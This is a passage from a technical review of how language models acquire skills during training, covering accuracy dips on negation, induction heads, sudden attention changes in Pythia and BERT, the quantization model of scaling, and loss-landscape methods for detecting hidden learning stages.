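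In the invented example, B and N grew smoothly and the flips were side effects of scoring. In the naming task, however, one part of the skill did appear abruptly. The suppressing head's attention to the second "John" rose from 1% to 85% between two neighbouring checkpoints, at most 0.7% of the run apart. The head's effect on the logit grew more slowly, reaching only about a fifth of its final size by step 3,000 and three quarters by step 5,000. A dip in accuracy can therefore occur whether the underlying skill improves smoothly or suddenly, and only measurements of its separate parts can show which happened.

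The official Pythia checkpoints are too far apart to follow this in detail. Dahiya and Blondin trained another 160-million-parameter model for 10,000 steps. According to its page, *Pythia-160M Retrained (seed 42), dense checkpoints* (2026), they saved it every 50 steps from step 100 to step 3,000 and every 200 steps after that. The model reached its low point at step 2,850. Its copying heads had a reliably harmful effect from step 1,800, while a group of suppressing heads had a reliably helpful effect only from step 6,000. The evidence for specific copying heads is weaker in this run than in the official model. The researchers compared the chosen heads in each model with 200 sets of similar heads. In the official model, the copying heads had an effect of 1.09, against at most 0.06 for any other set. In the retrained model, they had an effect of 0.319, against at most 0.316 for any other set.

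### How far the comparison with negation goes

Results on a small artificial task suggest that a common rule with a rarer exception is enough to produce a dip in accuracy. Dahiya and Blondin trained tiny networks on sequences of three symbols. In 90–98% of the sequences, the right answer was to repeat the last symbol. In the rest, the last symbol was the same as the first, and the right answer was the middle symbol. Accuracy on these exceptions fell below chance in all ten runs before recovering, and in nine runs the effect of disrupting the repeated symbol changed sign.

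The learning curve depends on how often the exception appears in training. When the researchers mixed naming sentences into ordinary text at 5% or 15%, the models' performance dipped in all three runs. At 30%, the models were above chance by the first test after training began, and with no naming sentences they never learned the task. Negated sentences are plausibly such an exception, because most text that mentions amphibians and then names an animal does name an amphibian. The effect of frequency also fits the experiment in which Zhang and colleagues added "not" to film reviews and found that more negated examples reduced the harm from model size.

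In the naming task, the wrong answer appears in the prompt, so a head that lowers the logit of a repeated word can nearly solve the problem. But "frog" does not appear in the negated prompt about amphibians, so the model has to work out which animals "not" excludes, which takes knowledge as well as a way to suppress words. This may be why the larger OLMo 2 levelled off near 54% on negation, while the smaller OLMo-1B went from 43.7% to 100% on naming.

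Some tasks with a tempting wrong answer show a dip followed by a recovery, but others do not. Dahiya and Blondin tested prompts that state the capitals of two countries and then ask for the first one again. Accuracy fell from 57% to 8% and then rose to 92%. They found no comparable reversal for sentence openings such as "The key near the cabinets", where the nearest noun suggests the wrong verb form.

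On some tasks the decline lasts. Michaelov and Bergen (2023), in *Emergent Inabilities?*, found eight tasks on which the 12-billion-parameter Pythia got worse during training while its general performance remained high. On five of these, the performance of larger models fell more as training went on. In one of the five, Memo Trap, the model must end a well-known saying with an unusual word, and in another, Pattern Match Suppression, it must break a repeated pattern. Two more come from TruthfulQA, whose questions have popular misconceptions as tempting answers. In the last, Hindsight Neglect, the model must judge whether a bet was sensible when its outcome suggests the opposite.

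None of the five is a test of negation, so they are relevant to it only by analogy. But they make it less safe to assume that every dip is temporary. If a model's familiarity with sayings grows faster than its ability to follow an instruction that goes against them, more training lowers the score, even if that ability is improving.

### Why associations may come first

Models learn simple word statistics before more complicated ones. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, compared the predictions of more than 1,400 checkpoints with n-gram probabilities, which measure how often a word follows the n − 1 words before it in the training text. With n = 1, this is the frequency of the word. Early in training, the models' predictions matched these frequencies best. The predictions then moved towards the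 probabilities for two-word sequences, then three-word sequences and so on up to five, and away from those for shorter sequences. The order was the same in models from 14 million to 12 billion parameters and in three network designs.

This order could produce a dip on the prompt "An animal that is not an amphibian is a ___". The four-word sequence "amphibian is a frog" is long enough to connect "amphibian" with "frog", but a sequence has to be six words long to include "not". That six-word sequence is probably too rare in the training text to give a useful count. Methods that estimate n-gram probabilities usually handle rare sequences by dropping the earliest word, which here is "not".

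The order is reversed in "A robin is not a ___", where a three-word sequence ending with the missing word includes "not", but it takes five words to include "robin". If short sequences are the main cause of the dip, it should be shallower or absent in sentences of this form. Testers could check this by trying both kinds of sentence on the same checkpoints.

Similarity in meaning could cause a dip in either sentence. Michaelov and colleagues found that, after the first 10 to 100 training steps, models gave higher probabilities to words similar in meaning to the rest of the sentence. They also cite an experiment by Misra and colleagues in which adding "airplane" before "I want to become a ___" made BERT more likely to answer "pilot". "Frog" is similar to "amphibian" wherever they appear in the sentence, and adding "not" hardly changes the average meaning of the sentence's words.

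Frequency, n-gram probability and similarity together explained up to 98% of the variation in the probabilities that the models gave to words in ordinary sentences. The models could still have learned to handle negation, because few words in ordinary text depend on a "not", so negation would have little effect on this figure, as with the average loss. The result is also a correlation, so it doesn't show that the models only count word sequences. A model that has learned what frogs are will give high probabilities to many of the same words as one that only counts sequences.

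The strength of an association probably depends on how often it appears in the training text. Biderman and colleagues measured the effect of frequency with sums, multiplications and trivia questions, and found that their larger Pythia models began to do better on frequent terms about halfway through training. In multiplication, the gap in accuracy between the most common tenth of numbers in the training text and the least common tenth widened as training continued. Frequency may not be the only cause, since common numbers also tend to be small or round and therefore easier to multiply. For trivia, they counted how often everything named in a question and its answer occurred together, which is closer to the kind of association that interferes with negation.

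If common facts have a larger B, their negated versions will be the last to become correct, even when the model applies "not" equally well to everything. Suppose N grows by 0.03 every 1,000 steps for every fact, as in the invented example, while B settles early at 0.5 for an obscure fact, 2 for an ordinary one and 4 for a very familiar one. The negated prompts then become correct at about steps 13,000, 63,000 and 130,000. Three testers who each chose a different topic would report three onsets for one steadily growing skill. They can avoid this problem by recording when N grows, provided that they measure it against a control word.

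## Narrow skills that do appear suddenly, and the attention patterns behind them

In the naming task, the share of one head's attention that went to the repeated name rose from almost none to most of it within 1,000 training steps. Dahiya and Blondin found a similar jump in the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, where the corresponding head's share rose from 6% to 72% between consecutive tested checkpoints. Other researchers have seen attention patterns form about as quickly, and in some of their experiments a skill appeared at the same time. These are the best cases of sudden onset, but none involves negation.

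### Induction heads

An induction head continues a pattern from earlier in the text. If "Dursley" followed "Mrs" once, the head makes "Dursley" more likely the next time "Mrs" appears. The circuit needs two heads in different layers:

1. A head in an earlier layer copies information about each token to the position after it. The position of "Dursley" then carries a record that the previous token was "Mrs".
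2. The induction head, in a later layer, starts from the current "Mrs" and looks for a position with that record. It attends to that position and raises the logit of the token there, "Dursley".

The rule works for any pair of tokens, so researchers can test for it with a random sequence that repeats, where memorised associations don't help.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) tracked how induction heads formed in 34 models. It measured how much lower the loss was at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th, which shows how well a model uses earlier text. In models with more than one layer, the difference was below 0.15 until about 2.5 billion tokens into training, then reached about 0.4 by 5 billion tokens and stayed there. A difference of 0.4 means the model gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at the 500th token as at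 the 50th.

Induction heads formed in the same window. The window covers one doubling of the training data and, for the large models, perhaps 1–2% of the run, so the rise is brief on both a logarithmic and a linear time axis. The score is continuous, so the jump cannot come from a pass/fail cutoff.

The change even shows up in the overall loss, which briefly falls more steeply than before or after. Olsson and colleagues call this a bump. Few narrow skills would be visible in the overall loss, but this one is, because repeated words and phrases are so common in ordinary text. As in the naming task, a new copying skill made predictions worse wherever the text broke the pattern. In the opening of a Harry Potter book, for example, the models became worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

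Two experiments suggest that the heads caused the improvement. A one-layer model cannot build the two-step circuit, and the one-layer models showed neither the bump nor much use of earlier text. Olsson and colleagues then changed the design so that one layer was enough. An attention head finds a token by its key, a kind of label, and they let each head blend a token's key with the key of the token before it:

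new k_j = σ(α) · k_j + (1 − σ(α)) · k_(j−1)

The model learned the value of σ(α), which lies between 0 and 1, during training. With this change, one-layer models did learn to use earlier text, and larger models learned this sooner. In the other experiment, the researchers disabled individual heads. In small attention-only models, disabling the induction heads eliminated almost all of the benefit from earlier text.

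The evidence is weaker for large models. Olsson and colleagues had no such ablations for their full-scale models and only about 15 checkpoints for each. They also mention another possible cause, that the models learned at that point to combine the work of different layers in general. Induction heads would then be one of several mechanisms that became possible together.

### Heads that follow the grammar of a sentence

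*Sudden Drops in the Loss* (Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2023) reports a sudden change in BERT, a model that fills in missing words. In a trained BERT model, some attention heads specialise in grammatical relations. For example, one might connect a noun with its adjective, and another a verb with its object. The researchers call this syntactic attention structure. They measured it by finding the best head for each relation and counting how often its strongest attention fell on the grammatically related word.

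Chen and colleagues trained the model from three seeds and analysed the first 300,000 steps. In every run, almost all of the structure appeared within a brief window at the start of a steep drop in the loss that spanned 20,000–30,000 steps. Soon afterwards, the models improved on BLiMP, a grammar test made up of minimal pairs in which one sentence is grammatical and the other is not.

They dated each onset by finding the step t at which a curve f bends upwards most sharply, using a fixed interval Δ:

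[f(t + Δ) − f(t)] − [f(t) − f(t − Δ)]

Like an elbow, this gives a date even when the curve changes gradually. Chen and colleagues provide better evidence of suddenness. The jumps remained when they used continuous scores, and when they replaced training steps with the overall size of the weights on the horizontal axis.

To test whether the structure matters for grammar, the researchers added a term to the loss that penalised or rewarded attention between grammatically related words. These are the average results after 100,000 steps. For GLUE, a set of general language tests, they trained each model further on the tests before scoring it.

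| Treatment of the structure | Loss | GLUE score | BLiMP accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Penalised throughout | 2.02 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Penalised for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.74 | 0.75 |

Penalising the structure also removed the later jump in BLiMP accuracy, so the two jumps are very probably connected. But the results are too weak to support Chen and colleagues' conclusion that the structure is necessary for complex grammar. Chance on BLiMP is 0.5, and the models that never developed the structure lost only about 30% of their margin over chance. The penalty also reduced the models' attention to some of the most useful words in a sentence, which could itself have lowered their accuracy.

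The timing of the penalty mattered too. When the researchers lifted it after a short time, the structure appeared sooner and more strongly than usual. After a much longer penalty, it never appeared with the usual spike. Under the penalty, the models began to improve in a different way around step 6,000, and lifting the penalty during that change produced the worst models. This suggests that the structure competes with other ways of predicting words, and that a model can fail to acquire it if the penalty is lifted too late. Chen and colleagues also warn that such jumps might disappear with a better network design or better training settings.

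### A copying problem in the Pythia models

In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani and colleagues looked for sudden changes in the small Pythia models. Their main test was a single prompt containing a string of numbers that ends in 9, followed by the same string without its last number. A model passed if its most probable next token was the missing "9". All ten runs at 160 million parameters and all ten at 410 million passed by the end of training.

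In one of the 410-million-parameter runs, the probability of the correct token stayed near zero for most of training and then rose very quickly to about 0.6, according to an accompanying post, *Why Language Model Capabilities Emerge Randomly* (2026). The paper places the jump between two consecutive checkpoints, 1,000 steps apart.

The model may have been learning during the flat stretch, because a rise in probability from one in a million to one in a hundred would look flat on this plot. The jump is harder to attribute to the plot's scale. If "near zero" means 1%, reaching 60% requires the log-odds of the correct token, ln(p / (1 − p)), to rise by about 5, which is a large change for 1,000 steps.

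To find out what had changed, the researchers compared the checkpoints just before and just after the jump. They gave both the same prompt, recorded which tokens each attention head in the later model attended to, and made the corresponding head in the earlier model attend to the same tokens. Everything else in the earlier model stayed the same, including the information the head picked up from those tokens. Two of the heads with the largest effects had clear patterns. One attended to the previous token and the other to the token to copy, much like the two steps of the induction circuit.

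According to the post, patching in these two patterns was enough to recover most of the gain. The paper emphasizes the number of heads, reporting that the probability rose further as the researchers patched more of them, up to 16. The two accounts are compatible if a pair of heads produces most of the gain and others add to it. Either way, the earlier model could already turn the right token into an answer once its heads attended to that token. The measured recovery is probably somewhat inflated, because the researchers chose the heads with the largest effects on the same prompt they used to measure the gain.

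The pattern was similar for three other tasks: completing a word that had appeared earlier, continuing a numbered list and naming the right person. In the naming task, one attention head at the end of the sentence attended heavily to "John" before the jump and mostly to "Mary" afterwards.

These results show that a model's answer to one prompt can change abruptly. They are weaker evidence that a whole skill appears suddenly, because Baherwani and colleagues found that the answers to different prompts for the same task changed at different times. They call this variation slight, but they based their main analysis on single prompts because of it. Average performance over many prompts could therefore rise gradually, as an average over training runs can.

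The prompts also shared only some of their important heads. In the seven runs of the 410-million-parameter model that solved every copying prompt tested, the researchers listed the 16 most important heads for each prompt and compared the lists. On average, the heads common to the lists made up 23% of all the heads on them, compared with about 5% for randomly chosen heads. In one run, the overlap was only 7%. The researchers suggest that a model may suddenly learn how to copy, but learn when to copy at different times for different prompts. That would explain why the prompts share some heads but are solved at different points in training, though the researchers have not tested it directly.

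### Why learning where to look can produce a plateau and a drop

In ordinary text there is no single correct attention pattern, so Baherwani and colleagues designed an artificial task that has one. The model reads 16 random bits, each 0 or 1, and has to produce 16 more. Each output bit depends on three of the input bits. It is 1 if an odd number of those three are 1, and 0 otherwise. In matrix form, the output is

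y = Ax mod 2

where x is the input and each row of A has three 1s that mark the relevant positions. The researchers chose A at random and kept it fixed throughout a training run, so the model had to discover which three inputs mattered for each output.

A model that attends to only two of the three relevant bits does no better than chance, because the remaining bit is equally likely to make the total odd or even. The loss therefore hardly falls until the model uses all three, and until then it gives little indication of how to adjust the weights. Once all three bits have some influence on the answer, increasing the influence of any one helps, and learning speeds up.

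A simplified calculation shows how much the number of parts matters. Suppose a skill has n parts, each of strength a, and its effect on the answer is aⁿ because every part has to work. Training strengthens each part in proportion to how much that would increase the effect, so, leaving out constants,

da/dt = aⁿ⁻¹

If a starts at 0.01 and training stops when it reaches 1, the time between a tenth and nine tenths of the gain is as follows:

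| Parts that have to work together | Width of the rise, as a share of training |
|---|---|
| 1 | 80% |
| 2 | 24% |
| 3 | 1% |

The figures depend on the starting strength. If a starts at 0.1, the width is 46% for two parts and 12% for three. Real networks are far more complicated, but the calculation shows how a smooth process can produce a sudden rise when several weak parts are useful only together.

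The trained models' total loss dropped in stages, and each drop came from the model learning one output bit after a long plateau. In one case, between training steps 2,500 and 3,000, two attention heads went from spreading their attention almost evenly to concentrating it on the right inputs. The order in which a model learned the output bits varied with the random seed.

When the researchers added a bonus to the attention scores of the correct positions, the model learned the task almost immediately, without the long plateaus. This is the best evidence that finding those positions was the hard part. In a harder version, with eight relevant bits out of 16, a normal model made almost no progress in 10,000 steps, while a model with the bonus solved the task in fewer than 1,000.

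The researchers describe this kind of learning as a search. That fits the result that the task was hardest when about half the inputs mattered, since that is when there are the most possible sets of relevant inputs. There are 12,870 ways to choose eight inputs from 16, but only 560 ways to choose three. Models with more heads also learned better, perhaps because each head can search separately. "Search" is still partly a metaphor, since training adjusts all the weights at once rather than trying one set after another.

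In a different artificial task, the same kind of skill can appear gradually or suddenly. The model predicts how a row of coloured cells will change, where each new cell depends on three neighbouring cells in the previous row. With short rows, the loss fell smoothly. With longer rows, the relevant cells were harder to find, and the loss plateaued before dropping sharply. With 512-cell rows, models made no progress in 10,000 steps. A bonus for the correct positions cut the plateau to about 100 steps, regardless of row length.

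These findings may not apply to large language models. The Pythia models in these experiments had at most 410 million parameters, and the tasks were simple. In both artificial tasks, the correct tokens to attend to depend only on position. An induction head has to find its target by content, and the researchers say that attention patterns that depend on content may behave differently.

### Sharp and steady learning in the same model

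A single model can learn some skills abruptly and others steadily. In *In-Context Algebra*, Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) trained small models on equations such as "km = k", in which each letter stands for an element of a mathematical group. Combining any two elements of a group gives another element in the group, a property called closure. One element, the identity, leaves any element it is combined with unchanged. The letters change meaning between sequences, so a model cannot memorise what "k" stands for and has to work it out from the other equations.

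Copying solves most of the problems, because the same equation often appears earlier in the sequence. When it doesn't, the model can sometimes use elimination. Suppose a group has only the elements k, m and p, and the sequence contains "km = k" and "kk = p". Combining k with different elements always gives different results, so "kp" has to be m. The model can also use the fact that m is the identity, which follows from "km = k", to work out that "mp" has to be p.

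Todd and colleagues tested each skill separately at checkpoints during training. The order was the same across seeds and model designs:

| Order | Skill | How it rose |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Putting "=" and commas in the right places | Sharply |
| 2 | Closure: predicting only letters from the right group | Sharply |
| 3 | Copying an earlier equation, then copying one with its letters swapped | Sharply |
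| 4 | Identity recognition and elimination, at the same time | Steadily |
| 5 | Associativity: chaining several equations together | Last, and only partly |

"Steadily" is relative here, because the researchers also say that identity recognition and elimination improved quickly once the model could copy. They report an abrupt rise in accuracy on problems that copying cannot solve, even though those two skills can solve about two thirds of them. Whether the later skills look sudden therefore depends partly on whether the tester scores them together.

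The order probably reflects usefulness as well as difficulty. In a full-length sequence, the model can answer about 90% of the problems by copying, so training rewards copying far more often than elimination.

The researchers linked copying to a single head by patching. When they replaced this head's activity with its activity from a sequence where copying was possible, the probability of the copied letter rose by 0.91 on average. No other head had an effect above 0.08.

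Identity recognition has two parts. One head raises the logits of both letters in the problem, and the copying head then lowers the logit of the identity. The model learned to raise both logits at about the same time as it learned closure, which gave it a score of around 50% on these problems, as if it were guessing between the two letters. It learned to lower the identity's logit later.

Elimination works in a similar way. The model promotes every letter in the group and suppresses the ones that the earlier equations rule out. Suppression comes later in these models, perhaps because there is little to suppress until the model has begun to promote candidates. Dahiya and Blondin suggest that suppression may likewise be useful in the naming task only after copying has developed, but they add that the training data could also explain the order.

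### Whether the explanation extends to negation

To complete "An animal that is not an amphibian is a", attention heads in different layers have to pass on information about "not", which seems similar to how the induction circuit works. If negation depends on learning several attention patterns at once, performance on it should plateau and then rise sharply. This is an inference from other skills, and no published experiment appears to have tested it on negation.

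Studies of finished models do show that attention is involved. *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (2026) looks for attention heads that affect a model's ability to identify a negating word and the part of the sentence it applies to. In GPT-J-6B and Qwen3-4B, the heads with the largest effects were in the middle and late layers. Yoon and colleagues found that particular heads work with neurons outside the attention layers to suppress the original answer, such as "Madrid", and promote a favoured alternative, such as "Paris". However, a circuit's dependence on attention in the finished model doesn't show how quickly it formed during training.

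There are also good reasons to expect negation to appear more gradually than copying. "Not" usually comes only a word or two before the word it negates, so the model has little text to search. By the time induction heads have formed, the model already has at least one head that passes information from each token to the next. The model also needs to look back at "amphibian" to complete the version of the sentence without "not". Most of the attention patterns that negation needs may therefore develop for other reasons, and the model would only have to learn how to use information that already reaches the right place. In the simplified calculation, negation would then be closer to missing one part than three.

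Partial progress is also more useful for negation than for the task with random bits. A model that only lowers the probability of "frog" whenever "not" appears nearby will make better predictions on many negated sentences. Training can reinforce this small improvement and then build on it. The last step also requires knowing which animals are not amphibians, which a model learns one fact at a time.

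The closest comparisons to negation give mixed results. In the algebra models, elimination, which means choosing from a set after excluding some of its members, improved steadily. In the naming task, the suppressing head abruptly began attending to its target, but its effect on the answer took longer to develop. The most plausible guess is that some components of negation form suddenly while the skill as a whole improves more slowly. Accuracy is a poor measure of either, because other attention components can override a model's response to "not", as Zhou and colleagues found.

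The patching method used on the Pythia models could test this directly. A tester would take the attention patterns for "not" from a late checkpoint, impose them on an earlier one, and measure how far "not" then shifts the logits compared with a neutral word. A large gain would mean that the earlier model had mainly been attending to the wrong tokens. If the gain were small, the earlier model probably lacked the later steps. The test would also need to track the relevant heads and the model's performance over training, as *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) does for words with several meanings. That paper follows both through all 154 checkpoints in nine additional runs of the 14-million-parameter Pythia.

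A simpler test would vary the distance between "not" and the word it negates. In the task with coloured cells, learning became slower and more abrupt as the relevant cells became harder to find. If the same is true of negation, the "not" in "The animal is not an amphibian" should begin to affect a model's predictions earlier in training, and more gradually, than the "not" in "It is not the case that the animal in the photograph by the door is an amphibian".

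## Discrete learning steps beneath a smooth loss curve

Most narrow skills affect far fewer tokens than copying does, so a model could learn each of them in a jump while its loss curve stayed smooth. According to one theory, this is how language models learn in general. Researchers can also look for hidden jumps without first choosing a skill to test.

### The quantization model

As models grow, their loss falls smoothly along a power law, while particular abilities seem to appear suddenly. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, tried to explain both facts with three assumptions:

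1. Predicting text depends on a list of separate skills and pieces of knowledge, which they call quanta. A model has either learned a quantum or not.
2. Some quanta reduce the loss more than others, and models learn the most useful ones first.
3. The frequencies with which text calls for the different quanta follow a power law.

Number the quanta k = 1, 2, 3 and so on, from the most to the least frequently needed. The share of tokens that need quantum k is

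p_k = k^−(α+1) / ζ(α+1)

where α is a positive constant and ζ(α+1) is the sum of k^−(α+1) over all k, which makes the shares add up to one. Suppose each token needs only one quantum, and that the loss on the token is b before the model learns that quantum and a afterwards. Once the model has learned the first n quanta, its average loss is

L_n = a + (b − a) · Σ_{k>n} p_k ≈ a + (b − a) · n^−α / (α · ζ(α+1))

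The second expression replaces the sum with an integral. The part of the loss that further learning can remove, L_n − a, therefore falls as a power of n.

Michaud and colleagues relate n to training time by assuming that a quantum needed half as often takes twice as many steps to learn. If the first quantum takes T steps, quantum n takes T · n^(α+1) steps, and the removable loss after S steps is proportional to S^(−α/(α+1)).

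Here is an example with α = 1, T = 100, b = 3 and a = 1. The last column gives the average loss if the model instead learned each quantum gradually, progressing linearly from 0.5 to 1.5 times the listed step.

| Quantum | Share of tokens | Step learned | Loss just before | Loss just after | Loss at that step with gradual learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61% | 100 | 3.000 | 1.784 | 2.392 |
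| 2 | 15% | 400 | 1.784 | 1.480 | 1.632 |
| 3 | 6.8% | 900 | 1.480 | 1.345 | 1.408 |
| 10 | 0.61% | 10,000 | 1.128 | 1.116 | 1.120 |
| 30 | 0.07% | 90,000 | 1.041 | 1.040 | 1.040 |

The first jump would be obvious on a plot, but the thirtieth lowers the loss by only about 0.001, which ordinary fluctuations would hide. Between steps 10,000 and 90,000, the removable loss falls by about two thirds, from 0.116 to 0.040, as the power law predicts.

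If the model instead learns gradually, taking from step 45,000 to step 135,000 to learn quantum 30, the loss is almost the same. A smooth power law in the average loss is therefore no evidence that the model learns in jumps. The power law also isn't specific to this theory. *The semantic landscape paradigm for neural networks* (2023) derives one from the barriers a network has to cross to reach a better solution, without assuming that skill frequencies follow a power law.

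### Quanta in an artificial task and in Pythia

Michaud and colleagues first built a dataset that satisfies their assumptions. It contains 500 subtasks, whose frequencies follow a power law. In each subtask, a small network receives 100 bits and has to determine whether an odd number of three particular bits are 1. Additional bits identify the subtask. The loss on each subtask stayed flat and then fell along an S-shaped curve. These drops came at different times, so the average loss declined smoothly.

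This shows that the mechanism can work, but the researchers had built the separate units into the data. Halving a subtask's frequency multiplied its learning time by about 1.75, rather than the expected 2. If negation behaved like one of these subtasks, doubling the share of training text that depends on "not" would make the model learn it in a little over 40% less time. Researchers could test this by training models on different mixtures of text.

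The researchers then measured the loss of seven Pythia models on about 10 million tokens of ordinary text. The loss dropped at one model size on some tokens, but improved over several sizes on most. Borrowing terms from genetics, they call the first kind of token monogenic, meaning it depends on one quantum, and the second kind polygenic, meaning it depends on many.

This contrast is between models of different sizes, not stages of training. Each size was also trained only once, and Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that some of the sharp drops could be noise. They did examine how the average loss changes over training, but the results fit their theory only loosely. The Pythia models' loss falls with size as a power law with an exponent α of about 0.083. From that value, the theory predicts an exponent of about 0.077 for training steps, but the measured exponents were between 0.037 and 0.06.

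An α of 0.083 also implies that individual quanta are tiny. A model would need about 4,200 times as many of them to halve its removable loss, and it would be hard to confirm so many one by one.

The idea of polygenic tokens makes the theory difficult to refute. A sudden drop in the loss on a token can be attributed to one quantum and a gradual drop to many, so no single curve could count against the theory. Michaud and colleagues call the assumption that everything a model learns is discrete "probably our riskiest assumption", and say that a smooth underlying process might be a simpler explanation of gradual improvement.

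The quantization model also treats quanta as independent. It assumes that each one a token needs lowers its loss separately, so learning another never makes a prediction worse. Negation doesn't fit this assumption well. As OLMo 2 learned which animals are amphibians, it probably got worse at completing "An animal that is not an amphibian is a", because it came to prefer "frog" more strongly, which is a wrong answer there.

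### Looking for quanta in a finished model

If quanta exist, researchers should be able to list them. Michaud and colleagues took 10,000 tokens that the 70-million-parameter Pythia model predicted correctly and with confidence. For each token, they computed the gradient, which measures how a small change in each weight would alter the loss on that token. Tokens with similar gradients probably rely on the same parts of the network, so the team grouped them into 400 clusters on that basis.

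Many of the clusters made sense. In one, the model continued a numerical sequence, which involves predicting a different number each time. But most clusters contained predictions of just one token, and some had no recognisable theme. The researchers also chose the number of clusters, so the algorithm would have produced 400 whether or not the model contained anything like 400 units.

The sizes of the clusters should follow the same power law as the frequencies of the quanta. In Pythia, the expected exponent was 1.08 and the measured one was 1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2. On the artificial task, where the true exponent was known to be 1.4, the same method gave about 1.1, so the agreement in Pythia is only weak support. The method also examines a finished model, so it can't show when the model learned whatever a cluster represents.

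Three of the theory's four creators, Ziming Liu, Michaud and Tegmark, later co-wrote *Physics of Skill Learning* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which describes skills in less absolute terms. According to the paper, a network can learn a skill completely, partially or not at all, and learning curves may jump, rise gradually or oscillate. They represent each skill with a level that varies continuously. For simplicity, they still assume in most of their analysis that skills are independent, which they concede may not be fully realistic.

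### Splitting the loss by direction and by example

In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra look for jumps during training itself. They note that one training step changes all the weights at once. If a skill depends on movement in one direction in the space of possible weights, that movement may have a sharp effect even when the total loss changes smoothly.

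Their method works as follows:

1. At intervals during training, find the direction in which the loss curves most steeply, at right angles to the directions already found.
2. For each example and each direction, estimate how much the latest movement in that direction changed the loss on that example.
3. Add up these changes over time, which gives a separate learning curve for every pair of example and direction.
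4. For each direction, group the examples whose curves have similar shapes and timing.

For an example x and a direction d of length one, the main term in the second step is

change in loss ≈ (d · g_x) × (d · Δθ)

where g_x is the gradient of the loss on x and Δθ is the change in the weights since the previous checkpoint. The researchers add a correction for curvature.

The researchers tested this on a 9-million-parameter model that learned to add three-digit numbers. In 907 + 526, the final digits add up to 13, so the model has to carry a 1 into the next column. Grouping examples by their ordinary loss curves separated the digits by column, but not by whether they involved a carry. Even in the best group, only 51% did. When the researchers grouped examples by direction, that figure rose to 97%, and the group contained about three quarters of all the digits that needed a carry. This is good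 evidence that the method can separate a narrow skill from others that a model uses on the same problems.

This result is much weaker evidence that the model learned to carry abruptly. The researchers count a group as having a hidden breakthrough if its curves bend most sharply, on average, after step 1,000, when the overall loss has levelled off. By this definition, 36% of the groups had one, compared with none of the groups based on ordinary loss. Even a gradual curve bends most sharply somewhere, so the 36% may include groups that changed late but slowly.

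The result also depends on the choice of directions. With random directions, the best group was still 90% carrying examples, but only 3% of groups had a hidden breakthrough. So the carrying examples stand out in almost any breakdown, while hidden breakthroughs appear mainly in the directions where the loss is most curved. Random directions may blur real jumps together, or the high-curvature directions may make ordinary learning look more sudden. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is right.

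For natural language, the researchers trained a model with 40 million parameters on English Wikipedia and examined it every 200 steps, or about 1.6 million tokens. Pythia's regular checkpoints are about 1,300 times further apart. The groups they found correspond to patterns in grammar and formatting, such as a comma after a parenthetical phrase or a repeated line break. Along one direction, the loss on noun phrases that rename a preceding noun moved the opposite way from the loss on similar phrases in lists. The researchers report sudden changes in several of these loss curves while the ordinary loss was smooth.

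None of the groups the researchers describe in the Wikipedia model is a reasoning skill. Their labels would probably have missed negation, because they used the parts of speech of only the predicted token and the three tokens before it. In "An animal that is not an amphibian is a", "not" comes before those three tokens. The researchers acknowledge that this labelling misses many skills. A tester could instead run the method on minimal pairs and see whether the negated sentences form their own group. This would be difficult on a large model, because the method requires closely spaced checkpoints and curvature calculations that take a lot of compute.

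### Measuring the shape of the loss around the weights

A different way to find hidden steps is to measure how many small changes to the weights would leave the loss almost unchanged. The measure is the local learning coefficient, from singular learning theory, the statistical theory in which the kind of solution that the data favour can switch abruptly. Take a set of weights at a low point of the loss, and let V(ε) be the volume of nearby weights whose loss is at most ε higher. As ε shrinks,

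V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ

leaving out a logarithmic factor. The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient. For a single weight w with loss w², the acceptable values lie between −√ε and √ε, so λ is 1/2. If the loss is w⁴, which is flatter near zero, λ is 1/4. A weight that has no effect on the loss adds nothing to λ. The coefficient is therefore low when the model has many ways to change without getting worse, and it also serves as a measure of the model's complexity.

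The theory concerns Bayesian inference, which assigns a probability to every possible set of weights. For n training examples, the most probable kind of solution is approximately the one with the lowest value of

F = n · L + λ · ln(n)

where L is the loss per example. Suppose solution B has a loss 0.01 lower than solution A, but its λ is higher by 10. With little data, A is more probable because it is simpler. B overtakes it at about 9,100 examples, and near that point it takes only about 500 more to turn odds of nine to one for A into nine to one for B. So the switch is brief. But ordinary training follows one path through the possible weights, and researchers don't yet know how closely that resembles Bayesian inference.

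In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) estimated the coefficient throughout the training of a two-layer language model with about 3 million parameters. Their algorithm samples nearby weights and measures how much higher the loss is there on average. They divided the run into stages at the points where the coefficient briefly stopped changing, then looked for what the model had learned in each stage.

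| Training steps | What changed in the model |
|---|---|
| 0–900 | It learned to predict the next token from the current one |
| 900–6,500 | It learned common short sequences and began to use word order |
| 6,500–8,500 | Heads that attend to the previous token developed |
| 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads developed, and the model made better use of earlier text |
| After 17,000 | The researchers found no significant change |

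Training runs with other random seeds went through similar stages. The method found these changes without testing for any particular skill, although the researchers needed such tests to interpret them. No stage matched a reasoning skill, which is unsurprising in such a small model. Hoogland and colleagues expect the coefficient for a whole network to show only large changes, such as the development of induction heads. They cite an extension of the method that measures parts of a network and different kinds of text, and researchers could apply it to negated sentences.

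Each stage is a period of change between two pauses rather than a sudden jump. The stage in which induction heads developed lasted 8,500 steps, as long as all the training before it. The heads of the induction circuit began to work together during the second stage, before the model's answers or attention patterns measurably changed. The researchers expect changes in larger models to be even more gradual. They linked the coefficient to the model's development by comparing their timing, and haven't shown that one causes the other.

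### The domino effect

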